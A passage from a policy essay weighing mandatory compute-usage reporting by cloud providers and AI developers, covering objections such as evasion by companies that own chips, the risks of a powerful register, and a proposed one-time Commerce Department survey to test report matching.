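Outsiders can already estimate the compute of the five largest developers, so a new report would mainly make those figures more precise. This is a good argument against elaborate rules for OpenAI or Google, but a much weaker one against reports on a start-up that rents 50,000 chips for three months.

Another objection is that the amount of compute used is a poor measure of danger. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptionally large amounts of compute. A determined group could obtain enough from domestic sources or smugglers. Governments would not find such a group by matching reports, so they would need other safeguards.

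A register of who uses the world's largest clusters would also give its holder considerable power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise information and power. A government could use the register to pressure a company it disliked, since a cloud provider can cut off a customer's access. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when the same system can both monitor and restrict compute.

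The most serious objection to reporting is that companies with something to hide could buy their own machines, rent abroad or split their contracts, while honest companies bore the burden of complying. Reports from cloud providers reduce this problem only for rented compute. For companies that own their chips, officials would have to rely on sales records, power data and inspections.

A single survey could test these arguments before Congress created a permanent reporting duty. The Commerce Department could probably use the same legal power as in its 2024 survey of AI developers to ask the largest American clouds for six months of tenant records, and the developers for their totals. If officials could explain nearly all the differences between the two, they would know that matching works for cooperative companies. They would also have a list of large tenants that had never reported to the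 government, and could judge from its length how much a permanent scheme could add.
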